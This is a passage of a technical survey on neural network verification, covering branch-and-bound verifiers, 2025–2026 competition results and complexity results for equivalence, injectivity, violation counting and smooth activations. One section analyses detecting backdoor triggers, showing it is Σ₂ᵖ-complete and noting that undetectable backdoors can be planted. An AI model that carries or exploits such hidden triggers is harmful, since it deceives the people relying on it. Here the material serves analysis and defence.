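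The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, took less than 2.5 seconds on most instances and 12.9 seconds on one of the slowest, not counting startup time. Some of this progress comes from faster hardware, since α,β-CROWN ran on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many simple calculations at once. However, another tool, nnenum, settled 183 instances without a GPU.

### Branch and bound

The best current tools use branch and bound, which combines relaxations with case splits. To prove that an output never exceeds a limit, such a tool proceeds as follows:

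1. Compute an upper bound on the output over the current region, using a relaxation.
2. If the bound does not exceed the limit, the property holds on this region.
3. Otherwise search for a violating input. If the search finds one, the property fails.
4. If it finds none, choose an undecided ReLU, meaning one that could still be on or off in this region. Split the region into the part where the ReLU is on and the part where it is off, and repeat the procedure for both.

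When no undecided ReLU remains, the network is affine on the region and a linear program gives the exact maximum. The procedure therefore always ends, given enough time. A tool can also split the input region into smaller boxes, which suits networks with few inputs, such as those of ACAS Xu.

The network for the triangle graph, for example, outputs |x₁ − x₂| + |x₁ − x₃| + |x₂ − x₃| for inputs between 0 and 1. Its true maximum is 2 and its relaxed bound is 3, and the limit is set between them at 2½.

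- Split on whether x₁ ≥ x₂. If so, the term |x₁ − x₂| is exactly x₁ − x₂, which can still be 1. The relaxation allows 1 for each of the other two terms, so the bound is still 3.
- Split again on whether x₃ ≥ x₁. If so, the order is x₃ ≥ x₁ ≥ x₂, which decides all six ReLUs. The output is 2(x₃ − x₂), at most 2, and this case is finished.
- If x₁ ≥ x₃ instead, the bound remains 3. One more split, on x₂ and x₃, fixes the order, and the bound drops to 2 in both cases.

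The case x₂ ≥ x₁ works the same way. The proof has six cases, one for each order of the three inputs, while six ReLUs have up to 64 on/off patterns.

A tight bound can remove the need for splits. If the limit is 3½, the relaxation proves the property without any. Interval propagation starts with a bound of 6, and each split that decides the sign of one difference lowers the bound by 1. Each case therefore needs three signs decided, which takes seven splits in total and produces eight cases.

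Verification can take exponential time because splitting can produce exponentially many cases. For example, a network that adds up the outputs of 20 separate triangles has 120 ReLUs, a true maximum of 40 and a relaxed bound of 60. The bound falls by 1 each time the splits fix the order of the inputs in one triangle, so to prove that the output never exceeds 50, every case must fix the order in at least ten triangles. Each triangle has six possible orders, so the proof has at least 6¹⁰ cases, or about 60 million. But if the relaxation includes the inequality that each triangle contributes at most 2, the proof needs no splits. Several tools search for extra inequalities of this kind, called cutting planes.

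Other improvements reduce the computation for each case or skip some cases entirely. For an undecided ReLU, the line λz lies below max(0, z) for every slope λ between 0 and 1, and the choice of slope affects the final bound. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes how α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes step by step to improve the bound. α,β-CROWN includes the on/off conditions from the splits in the same calculation, so it avoids solving a linear program for every case, and a GPU can process thousands of cases at once. The tool NeuralSAT uses a method from programs that solve logic formulas. It records combinations of on/off states that led to a contradiction and skips every later case that contains one of them.

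The 2026 competition also gives an idea of how much bounds can prove without splitting. One participant, SuperSimple, searches for a violating input and then computes relaxed bounds for the whole region, but never splits it. It proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. In a malware recognition benchmark, it settled 149 of 150 instances. The overall comparison understates what plain bounds can do, because the people who proposed some of the image benchmarks first removed the properties that a simple relaxation could prove.

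### Networks trained for verification

Training a network to have tight relaxed bounds also reduces the number of splits. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses image classifiers trained this way. Its author, Konstantin Kaulen, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, for up to 1,000 seconds each. The table shows his results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no permitted alteration changes the classification.

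| Largest change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Training against larger changes left few timeouts but reduced the networks' accuracy by more than a quarter. For changes of 2/255, the wide network is slightly more accurate than the standard one but has a lower certified accuracy. It may still be the more robust of the two, because the verifier reached no verdict on 14.3% of its images, and some or all of those could be safe.

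Across all six networks in Kaulen's study, α,β-CROWN timed out on 5% of 60,000 properties. For the competition, Kaulen selected 60 instances, including 18 that had timed out and 18 that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60. That share is low mostly because he chose many difficult instances, so it is a poor estimate of how often verification of such networks succeeds.

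A program called ReluSplitter makes a network harder to verify without changing what it computes. It rewrites the network so that ReLUs that were always on or always off become undecided. In the benchmark built with it, α,β-CROWN settled all 120 instances and SuperSimple settled 52.

### Competition results

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has taken place every year since 2020. The organizers run all tools on cloud computers of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout scores 0. The time limits for all instances of a benchmark should total at most six hours.

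*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with 16 regular and nine additional benchmarks. Eight teams entered and one withdrew. α,β-CROWN came first, as it had every year since 2021, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The developers of α,β-CROWN had added a method that discards parts of a region where the property is already proven. They report that this cut the running time by more than half on one family of control problems.

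The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN won again and settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. It found a violation in 1,182 and reported a proof in the other 1,982. Almost a third of all instances concern sentence-classification networks with only about 4,000 parameters (weights and biases), and α,β-CROWN settled every one of these. It settled 91% of the rest. It also settled all 245 instances in six additional benchmarks.

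Second place went to Vibecheck, with 3,108 instances. Its developers at Stony Brook University wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the regular benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Logic formulas rewritten as networks | up to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100 seconds | 100 of 100 |
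| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 10 minutes | 32 of 32 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet, photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 8 minutes | 36 of 45 |
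| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters poorly predicts how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every property of it in the benchmark. Some of those properties allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's behavior fixed. The largest lattice networks have 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and verifying such networks takes polynomial time when the number of inputs is fixed. Transformers multiply values that both depend on the input, so a verifier has to relax more than just the activation functions. The traffic sign networks replace most numbers with +1 or −1. α,β-CROWN found violations in 36 of the traffic sign instances, but no tool proved any of the properties.

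For the logic-formula benchmark, Edoardo Manino randomly generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3SAT formulas, with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses. He turned them into ReLU networks with gadgets like those Katz and colleagues used to prove NP-hardness. Four tools settled all 100 instances. This is consistent with the theorem, because solving a finite set of instances doesn't show that every network can be verified in polynomial time. Competition instances are also not a random sample, since benchmark designers often leave out properties that are too easy. In addition, tool developers tune their settings for particular benchmarks.

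The results show that many practically motivated properties have proofs with few enough cases for one GPU to handle. But a network with fewer ReLUs than one ACAS Xu network can still require too many cases for plain branch and bound, as the 20 triangles do.

A positive answer in the competition is also weaker evidence than a negative one. The organizers test every reported violation on the network, but accept a reported proof unless another tool finds a valid violating input. SobolBox, for instance, received full marks on the lattice networks, although it only evaluates the network at many points and looks for the most extreme outputs. Its author says its positive answers are not proofs.

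The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This would be a large advance if the proofs are correct. The benchmark's creators removed most instances with violations and warn that it may therefore fail to expose false proofs. On other benchmarks, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid violating input.

Even the best tools make mistakes. α,β-CROWN received one penalty, on a benchmark with violations hidden where standard searches rarely find them, and NeuralSAT received 94 penalties across all regular benchmarks. On an additional cruise control benchmark, α,β-CROWN reported that 34 of 50 properties hold, while Vibecheck reported that 17 fail, so they contradict each other on at least one property. Both tools can still receive full points because the rules tolerate small rounding errors in the output. Ladner and colleagues say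 that a long-term goal for the competition is to have tools produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### Larger networks and several GPUs

Large networks can exhaust a verifier's memory before it reaches its time limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin therefore tested two ways of splitting the work across two GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each.

One approach divides the weights and the calculation between GPUs. On a network with 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 ReLUs, about 1.07 billion weights, it cut the memory needed per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. The experiment did not test whether the bounds were tight enough to prove anything. The approach is incomplete because it computes relaxed bounds without splitting, and it falls back on intervals inside deeper networks. On a digit classifier with six layers of 256 units, the bounds became looser by more than 700.

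The alternative is to store half of each layer's weights on each GPU and reassemble each layer only when the calculation reaches it. The bounds are identical to those from a single GPU, and the method works with branch and bound, so it can be part of a complete verifier. It reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks when the tool only computed bounds. With branch and bound it saved no memory, because the verifier stores a separate slope for every ReLU in every subproblem. For the digit classifier, the weights take about 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that future work should divide the slopes between GPUs instead.

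Two GPUs can thus compute bounds for a network with a billion weights, but the largest network with proven properties in the competition is VGG-16, a 2014 design with 138 million parameters. The largest version of the language model Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, about 3,000 times as many. The difference is far greater for transformers, the type of network on which language models are based. The vision transformer benchmark uses deliberately shallow and narrow networks to keep verification feasible, and the largest Llama 3.1 has about five million times as many parameters as these networks.

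The sentence classification benchmark works around this limit. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 ReLUs classifies that list. The verifier checks only the small network, on a box that contains the lists for several rewordings of a sentence. A proof covers every point in that box, but another rewording could produce a list outside it.

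## Questions harder than finding one bad input

The verifiers in the competition all check whether any input in the region gives a forbidden output. Other questions are whether two networks always agree, how many inputs violate a property, and whether a single pattern of pixels can fool a classifier on every image. The order of "exists" and "for all" in such a question largely determines its complexity class.

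### From quantifiers to complexity classes

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, derives this rule from a theorem that Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985. The theorem concerns statements about real numbers that use addition, comparison, rational constants, "and", "or" and "not", with all the quantifiers at the front. A ReLU network fits into such a statement. Each ReLU contributes its on and off conditions, joined by "or", and the whole network becomes a formula whose length is proportional to the network's size. By Sontag's theorem, the class depends on how often the quantifiers switch:

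- "there is an x such that …" is in NP, like reachability;
- "for every x, …" is in coNP, like verification;
- "there is a y such that for every x, …" is in a class called Σ₂ᵖ;
- "for every y there is an x such that …" is in a class called Π₂ᵖ.

Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ form the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The inputs determine the values inside the network, so those values add no further switches between "there exists" and "for all".

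The rule gives upper bounds. A particular question may be easier than its quantifiers suggest, so every completeness result needs its own hardness proof. The rule applies only when the activation functions are piecewise linear and the unknowns are inputs. An unknown weight would multiply another unknown, which Sontag's theorem does not cover.

### Do two networks compute the same function?

Two networks f and g are equivalent if

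for every x, f(x) = g(x).

Wurm's *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* proves that deciding whether two ReLU networks compute the same function is coNP-complete. A certificate that they differ is like one for reachability, but it contains an activation pattern for each network and specifies an output on which they disagree.

Wurm later gave a short proof of hardness. He turns a 3SAT formula with m clauses into a network M that outputs the number of true clauses when every input is 0 or 1. At any other input, M outputs at most the number of clauses that are true after rounding each input to 0 or 1. The network

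ReLU(M(x) − (m − 1))

is therefore 0 everywhere exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Comparing it with a network that always outputs 0 decides whether the formula is satisfiable.

Stargalla and colleagues show that deciding whether two networks f and g compute the same function takes polynomial time with one hidden layer and is coNP-hard for any fixed number of hidden layers above one. With one hidden layer, the difference f − g can bend only along the hyperplanes where its ReLUs switch, so an algorithm can check each hyperplane in turn to see whether the bends there cancel. If they all cancel, the difference is affine, and evaluating it at d + 1 suitably chosen points, where d is the input dimension, shows whether it is zero. By contrast, checking that an output stays below a limit is coNP-complete even with one hidden layer.

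*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a polynomial-time test for whether two networks with two hidden layers agree on all real inputs. The test assumes that the architecture has a bottleneck and that the weights are generic, meaning free of special coincidences. Dropping either assumption makes the problem hard.

### Is there a smaller equivalent network?

A network N is minimal if

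for every smaller network M there is an x with M(x) ≠ N(x).

A network N is minimal if no smaller network computes the same function. To show that N is not minimal, one guesses a smaller network and checks that it is equivalent to N, which is a coNP question. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* uses this argument to place minimality in Π₂ᵖ and leaves open whether it is complete for that class. Wurm later pointed out that the argument assumes the smaller network's weights have polynomially many digits, and nobody has shown that they always do.

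Deleting units one by one doesn't always lead to a minimal network. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) outputs x, and deleting either or both of its hidden units changes the function. But a network without any hidden units can also output x by connecting the input directly to the output.

*The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset* (Myrisiotis, 2026) avoids the question of digits by supplying the numbers in advance. The task is to decide whether they can be arranged as the weights and biases of a network that matches a target network, with a limit on the number of neurons. If the match may be off by up to 1 on the unit cube, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even when the networks have no hidden neurons and the supplied numbers are all identical.

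Exact agreement on all real inputs is easier when the limit on neurons is fixed, although the question has the same quantifiers. Polynomially many test inputs are then enough to tell apart any two candidates that compute different functions. The question splits into two parts:

- Does some candidate match the target on the test inputs? This is in NP.
- Does every candidate that matches there also match everywhere else? This is in coNP.

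Questions that combine one NP condition with one coNP condition form the class DP. Myrisiotis proves that the problem is DP-complete when the limit is three neurons, including the output.

Minimizing the number of neurons is hard even with a single input variable. Lee (2026), in *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, considers the smallest network with two hidden layers whose total error over the whole input space stays below a tolerance. Finding its size is NP-hard for every fixed number of input variables d. In the proof, an unsatisfiable formula gives a target that needs no hidden neurons, while a satisfiable one gives a target that needs at least d + 2. A network without hidden neurons has finite error only if it computes the zero function. The proof therefore relies on the difficulty of telling whether the target is close to zero, and is weaker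 evidence that designing a small network for a known function is hard.

### Can two inputs share an output?

A network is injective if different inputs always give different outputs:

for all x and x′, if x ≠ x′ then f(x) ≠ f(x′).

A network is injective if no two inputs give the same output. Applications that reconstruct an input from an output need injectivity, but it can be a risk when inputs are private. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, by Froese, Grillo and Skutella, proves that deciding injectivity is coNP-complete even for a single layer of ReLUs. Such a layer is not injective exactly when, in some region of the input space, the weight vectors of the active ReLUs do not span that space. The input can then move in some direction within the region without changing the output.

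The hardness proof starts from a graph whose edges are arrows. Each node i has a number xᵢ, which is 0 for the last node and an input for all others. An arrow from i to j becomes the unit ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ). For the cycle 1 → 2 → 3 → 1, with x₃ = 0, the layer outputs

ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₁).

The inputs (−2, −1) and (−2, −1½) both give (0, 0, 2), so the layer is not injective. At both inputs, only the ReLU for the arrow from 3 to 1 is on, and that arrow doesn't involve node 2, so this change in x₂ doesn't affect the output. If every pair of nodes had arrows in both directions, the outputs would determine every difference and its sign, and the layer would be injective.

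The ReLUs that are off belong to arrows from a smaller number to a larger or equal one. If all the numbers differ, these arrows cannot form a cycle. The layer therefore fails to be injective exactly when removing some set of arrows that contains no directed cycle disconnects the graph. Deciding whether such a set exists is NP-complete.

The problem is manageable for a single layer with few input dimensions. Froese and his coauthors search for a region where the weight vectors of the active ReLUs do not span the input space. At each step, the search succeeds if some input turns off every ReLU that could add a new direction. Otherwise, by Helly's theorem on convex sets, some group of d + 1 of these ReLUs always has at least one on, where d is the number of input dimensions. The program tries each ReLU in the group, and every choice adds a new direction, so there are at most about (d + 1)ᵈ cases.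 For five input dimensions this is 7,776, however many ReLUs the layer has, whereas fifty ReLUs can produce 2.4 million regions. The method doesn't extend directly to deep networks, because a later layer only has to separate the values that reach it.

### Can the network produce every output?

A network is surjective if

for every y there is an x with f(x) = y.

Deciding whether a network f with a single output takes every real value y is NP-complete, although the question has the "for every y there is an x" form typical of Π₂ᵖ. Let f₀ be f with all biases deleted. Multiplying the input of f₀ by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, and the biases change the output of f by at most a fixed amount. If f₀ is positive at one input and negative at another, scaling up these two inputs makes f arbitrarily large and arbitrarily negative, and by continuity f takes every value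 in between. These two inputs therefore certify that f takes every real value. With one hidden layer, it is easy to find an input where f₀ is not zero, unless f₀ is zero everywhere, but finding an input where f₀ has the opposite sign is hard, as in the network for weighted cuts.

Nobody has settled the case of two or more outputs. Froese, Grillo and Skutella suspect that it is Π₂ᵖ-complete.

Surjectivity is sometimes clear from the architecture alone. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) considers a block that normalizes its input x, applies a continuous function to the result, and adds x. Normalization keeps the function's output bounded, so x dominates the sum when x is large. The block can therefore produce every output, whatever its weights. Many transformers contain blocks of this form.

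### How many inputs violate the property?

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, ask for the number of inputs in the region X with an output in the forbidden set U:

#{ x in X : f(x) in U }.

A continuous region X usually contains either no inputs that violate the property or infinitely many, so the inputs are restricted to a grid, such as all numbers with two decimal places. The violation rate is the share of grid points in X that violate the property. In an example with two inputs between 0 and 1, the grid has 101² = 10,201 points, of which 8,951 (87.7%) violate the property.

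Counting the violations is #P-complete. The problem is in #P because a grid point has a short description and one run of the network checks it. It is #P-hard because counting the satisfying assignments of a 3SAT formula reduces to it. For example, the formula that became a network with eleven ReLUs has ten satisfying assignments, and the network reaches its target at exactly ten points. Marzari and colleagues use the 2017 construction by Katz and colleagues, in which fractional inputs can also reach the target. The corrected gadget of Sälzer and Lange excludes those inputs. The ten points have zero volume, so a network can have a violation rate of zero by volume and still be unsafe.

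Restricting inputs to a grid also limits the number of digits in the answer. Myrisiotis shows that over continuous inputs, even a network's average squared error can be a fraction with exponentially many digits.

To count exactly, Marzari and colleagues ask a complete verifier whether a box contains a violating input and whether it contains a safe one. If it contains both, they cut the box in half and repeat. They also built a faster randomized method, CountingProVe:

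1. Draw some violating inputs and cut the box so that about half of them lie on each side.
2. Keep one side at random, and continue until an exact count finishes within a fraction of a second.
3. After s cuts, multiply the number of violations found by 2ˢ.

Each violating input survives each cut with probability ½, so the estimate is correct on average, even if a cut splits the inputs unevenly. The program lowers each of 350 estimates slightly and reports the smallest, which is a valid lower bound on the violation rate with probability at least 99%. Counting the safe inputs the same way gives an upper bound.

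| Network | Inputs | Exact rate | Exact method's time | Bounds from CountingProVe | CountingProVe's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 ReLUs | 2 | 55.2% | 196 minutes | 54.1% to 57.5% | 34 minutes |
| 64 ReLUs | 5 | none | over 24 hours | 48.6% to 52.2% | 124 minutes |
| 64 ReLUs | 10 | none | over 24 hours | 74.3% to 77.2% | 300 minutes |
| One ACAS Xu network | 5 | none | over 24 hours | 2.4% to 5.2% | 240 minutes |

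Random sampling can give similar information much faster. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 26,500 random inputs are enough to estimate the violation rate to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, and running an ACAS Xu network that many times takes seconds. Sampling fails when violations are extremely rare, because distinguishing a tiny rate from zero is as hard as reachability. The violation rate weights all inputs in the region equally, so it is not the probability of an error in flight.

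### One trigger for all inputs

A network with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels that makes an image classifier choose the attacker's class. In Wurm's definition, the trigger overwrites a fixed patch of the input with values from a finite list, and the question is:

Is there a single trigger t such that, for every input x in X, writing t over the patch in x makes the network assign the result to the target class?

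Deciding whether there is a trigger that works on every input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for ReLU networks. The problem is in Σ₂ᵖ because one can guess a trigger and then check that it works on every input, which is an ordinary verification problem.

The hardness proof uses the clause-counting network M again. Some of the formula's variables form the patch, and the others remain free. The network has two classes, with scores M(x) and m − ½, and the second is the target. A trigger therefore works if it makes the formula false for every setting of the free variables. Take the earlier formula with three clauses:

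(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃).

If the patch contains X₀, X₁ and X₂, setting all three to 0 makes the first clause false whatever X₃ is. M is then at most 2, which is below 2½, so the trigger works. If the patch contains only X₁ and X₂, no trigger works, because for each of the four settings of X₁ and X₂, some choice of X₀ and X₃ satisfies the formula. Deciding in general whether some setting of the patch variables makes the formula false for every choice of the other variables is a standard Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem.

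Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no polynomial-time program can always detect triggers by calling a verifier polynomially many times, even if it chooses each call based on the earlier answers. If one could, every problem in Σ₂ᵖ and in the higher levels of the hierarchy, which allow more switches between quantifiers, could be solved the same way. Most researchers think such a collapse is unlikely.

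Trying every trigger quickly becomes impractical, since a patch of 16 pixels with four possible values each has about 4.3 billion triggers. When a trigger fails on some input, the verifier returns that input, which may also rule out many other triggers. This can make the search much shorter in practice, but the theorem implies that no such shortcut always works. Existing detectors such as Neural Cleanse also search over candidate triggers, using heuristics.

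The proof requires trigger values to come from a finite list. In M, an input of ½ makes both a variable and its negation false. If triggers could be any real numbers, a trigger of ½ would falsify even the clause "u or not u", and the network would appear to have a backdoor although the formula is always true. Wurm suggests that this might explain why detectors that treat pixels as continuous sometimes reconstruct triggers that nobody planted, but his evidence is a single constructed network, not a trained one. With real-valued triggers, the problem is still in Σ₂ᵖ, but nobody knows whether it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

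A positive answer doesn't prove tampering, since a harmless network that always outputs the target class also has a "trigger". The definition also misses some backdoors, because a real attack can succeed without working on every input. The result is about the worst case. Wurm contrasts it with 2022 work by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, who showed under standard cryptographic assumptions that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient program detects.

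Wurm is the preprint's only author. He used a language model to propose definitions and draft arguments, and he says he checked every proof. The proof of the backdoor theorem is short enough to check by hand.

### Leaks, vulnerability and faulty weights

Wurm classifies several other security questions in the same way.

| Property | Question | Class for ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|
| Non-interference | Do any two inputs with the same public part give the same output? | coNP-complete |
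| Monotonicity | Does raising one particular input never lower the output? | coNP-complete |
| Identifiability of inputs | Are any two inputs whose outputs lie in a given set at most δ apart? | coNP-complete |
| Universal vulnerability | For every input, is there a small change that alters its class? | In Π₂ᵖ; hardness open |
| Indistinguishable groups | For every input from either group, does the other group have one with nearly the same output? | In Π₂ᵖ; hardness open |
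| Weight faults | Do some weights within given tolerances and some input in X give a forbidden output? | Complete for the existential theory of the reals |

Non-interference means that the secret part of the input does not affect the output. An equivalence checker can decide it by comparing two copies of the network that share the public inputs but have separate secret ones. Trained networks will rarely satisfy this condition exactly, but allowing the two outputs to differ by up to δ adds no quantifier, so the relaxed version is also in coNP. Comparing two groups is different because it requires a matching input to exist in the other group.

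The weight-fault question is not known to be in the polynomial hierarchy, because the unknown weights multiply other unknown numbers. Suppose an input of 1 passes through two units without an activation function, and both connections use the same stored weight a. The output is a². If the stored value is 1.4 with a tolerance of 0.1, the only fault that gives an output of exactly 2 is a = √2, which is irrational. For networks without activation functions, questions about inputs reduce to linear programs, but the weight-fault question is complete for the existential theory of the reals, even when the tolerances shrink as the number of weights grows.

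The proof relies on the network using some weights in two places, as convolutional networks do. Wurm leaves open how hard the problem is when every connection has its own weight and tolerance. For shared weights, his theorem rules out a general translation into an MILP of polynomial size, unless the existential theory of the reals is no harder than NP.

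## Smooth activations and finite-precision arithmetic

The NP-completeness of reachability for ReLU networks depends on two assumptions: every unit computes a piecewise linear function, and the network calculates with exact real numbers. Networks with smooth activation functions break the first assumption. Two common ones are

sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and tanh(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/(eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ).

Sigmoid and tanh are S-shaped curves that rise from 0 to 1 and from −1 to 1 respectively. For networks that use them with exact arithmetic, nobody knows whether any algorithm can always answer the verification question. Computers round, however, so the networks people run do not use exact arithmetic. An algorithm that always answers the question does exist for machine numbers, but a property proved for the exact network can fail for the rounded one.

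### Units that square their input

Activation functions that polynomials can describe lie between ReLU and sigmoid in difficulty. Suppose that some units output the square of the number they receive. The network can then multiply two numbers a and b, because

ab = ½((a + b)² − a² − b²).

A network with squaring units can compute the polynomial p in each equation p = 0 of a system, with the unknowns as its inputs. Some input makes every output 0 exactly when the system has a real solution. Deciding whether a real solution exists is complete for the existential theory of the reals, so reachability for these networks is at least as hard. Reachability also belongs to that class, because a squaring unit with input z and output h adds only the equation h = z².

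The same membership argument covers every semialgebraic activation function, meaning one whose graph can be described by polynomial equations and inequalities. An example is z/√(1 + z²), whose output h satisfies h²(1 + z²) = z² and hz ≥ 0. This function is smooth and S-shaped, much like tanh, yet exact verification of networks that use it is still decidable in polynomial memory. The obstacle with tanh is therefore the exponential function in its definition, not its shape.

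The choice of distance used to measure perturbations can also introduce quadratic conditions. Wurm's proof in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* that robustness is in coNP requires distances that lead to linear inequalities. A limit on Euclidean distance gives a ball instead of a box, and Wurm describes this change as crossing the presumably large gap between NP and the existential theory of the reals. For ReLU classifiers, however, a single ball does not seem to make the problem that much harder. Within one linear piece of the network, the nearest misclassified point is the solution of a convex quadratic program, which can be solved in polynomial time. The difficulty grows when a network can use the result of one multiplication as an input to another.

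### Tarski's exponential function problem

Even running a network with sigmoid or tanh units on a single input can be a problem. A program may only be able to approximate the output, and Wurm points out that it might then be impossible to tell which of two class scores is larger. Suppose the scores are tanh(1) and 2·sigmoid(2) − 1, which both begin 0.76159. Computing enough digits would reveal a difference if there were one, but the scores are equal, and no number of digits can prove that. A program has to use the identity tanh(z) = 2·sigmoid(2z) − 1, and a general verifier would have to detect every equality of this kind.

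Alfred Tarski proved that a program can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparison and quantifiers. Tarski's exponential function problem is the question of whether this remains true when statements may also use the exponential function. It has been open since the 1950s.

Isac, Zohar, Barrett and Katz connected it to verification in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*. One direction of their theorem assumes a program that decides all statements with the exponential function. To verify a network, one replaces every unit h = sigmoid(z) with the equation

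(eᶻ + 1)·h = eᶻ,

and treats tanh similarly. The verification question becomes a statement that the assumed program can decide. A positive answer to Tarski's problem would therefore make exact verification decidable for sigmoid and tanh networks. The technique comes from earlier work by Ivanov and colleagues, who also showed that verification is decidable without any such assumption if the network has only one hidden layer of sigmoids.

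The opposite direction assumes a verifier and uses it to solve Tarski's problem. Here the verifier must also handle a less common activation function,

NLReLU(z) = ln(ReLU(z) + 1).

The proof uses the network to compute logarithms. For a number x between 0 and 1, the query looks for inputs p and q with sigmoid(p) = x and tanh(q) = x. For these inputs,

p − 2q + NLReLU(x) = ln x.

For example, if x is ½, then p = 0, q ≈ 0.549 and NLReLU(x) ≈ 0.405, which gives −0.693, the logarithm of ½. For x above 1, NLReLU(x − 1) is already ln x. Logarithms turn products into sums, so for positive numbers the condition ln a + ln b = ln c means that c = ab. The verifier can therefore decide whether any real numbers satisfy given conditions with products and logarithms.

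Statements in Tarski's problem can also use "for all". Every statement with the exponential function is equivalent to one that uses only "there exists", but nobody knows how to find it in general. Isac and his coauthors avoid this difficulty by using the function e^(1/(1 + x²)) instead. Macintyre and Wilkie had shown how to find the equivalent statement for this function. They had also shown that a method for deciding all statements about it would solve Tarski's problem.

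The paper's abstract states the equivalence for a set of activation functions "including Sigmoid and tanh", but the paper proves the second direction only for networks that may also contain NLReLU. It lists removing NLReLU as future work. Since tanh is a rescaled sigmoid, the proof of this direction relies on NLReLU. For networks with only sigmoid, tanh and ReLU units, verification could be decidable even if Tarski's problem has a negative answer.

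For training, a similar equivalence needs only the sigmoid. *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (2023) shows that training sigmoid networks is decidable exactly when "there exists" statements about real numbers with the exponential function are decidable. In training, the weights are unknowns that multiply other unknowns, so the problem can express products without logarithms.

Macintyre and Wilkie also proved that Tarski's problem has a positive answer if Schanuel's conjecture is true. This conjecture in number theory says, roughly, that exponentials satisfy no polynomial equations beyond those that follow from rules such as e^(a + b) = eᵃ·eᵇ. Whenever two outputs were exactly equal, a program could then find the reason. If the conjecture holds, exact verification is decidable for networks with sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and NLReLU units. However, the conjecture is unproven, and decidability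 alone would not limit the running time.

Some smooth activation functions make verification undecidable. Suppose a network has sine units, squaring units and unbounded inputs. Requiring sin(p) = 0 for an input p between 3 and 4 forces p = π, and requiring sin(x) = 0 for any other input x forces x to be a whole number times π. By using powers of p to cancel the factors of π, the network can express whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, which no program can decide for every such equation. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) cites a related theorem by Richardson as a warning about smooth activations. The construction relies on sine crossing zero infinitely often, so it does not carry over directly to sigmoid and tanh, which only increase.

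### Allowing a margin of error

Verification with smooth activations becomes decidable if the verifier may answer either way in borderline cases. Bournez and colleagues define such a version with a tolerance δ. The verifier must answer "reachable" if some output lies within δ of the target set, and "unreachable" if every output is more than 2δ away from it. Otherwise, either answer is acceptable.

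Suppose that outputs of 0.5 or more are forbidden and δ is 0.01. The verifier must return "reachable" if the network's largest output is at least 0.49 and "unreachable" if that output is below 0.48. Between these values, it may return either. An "unreachable" result therefore proves that every output is below 0.49, which is enough for safety. A "reachable" result guarantees only that the largest output is at least 0.48, so it may be a false alarm.

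This version is in NP because an input with polynomially many digits can serve as a certificate. An input that exactly reaches the target may need infinitely many digits, but a nearby input with a short description gives almost the same output. The layers can magnify the difference between the two inputs exponentially, but each additional binary digit halves that difference, so polynomially many digits are enough. A program can then check the certificate by approximating the output to within a small fraction of δ, without determining whether two numbers are exactly equal.

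The problem is also NP-hard, even for networks with only six units per layer. Bournez and colleagues prove this for every activation function that meets the following conditions:

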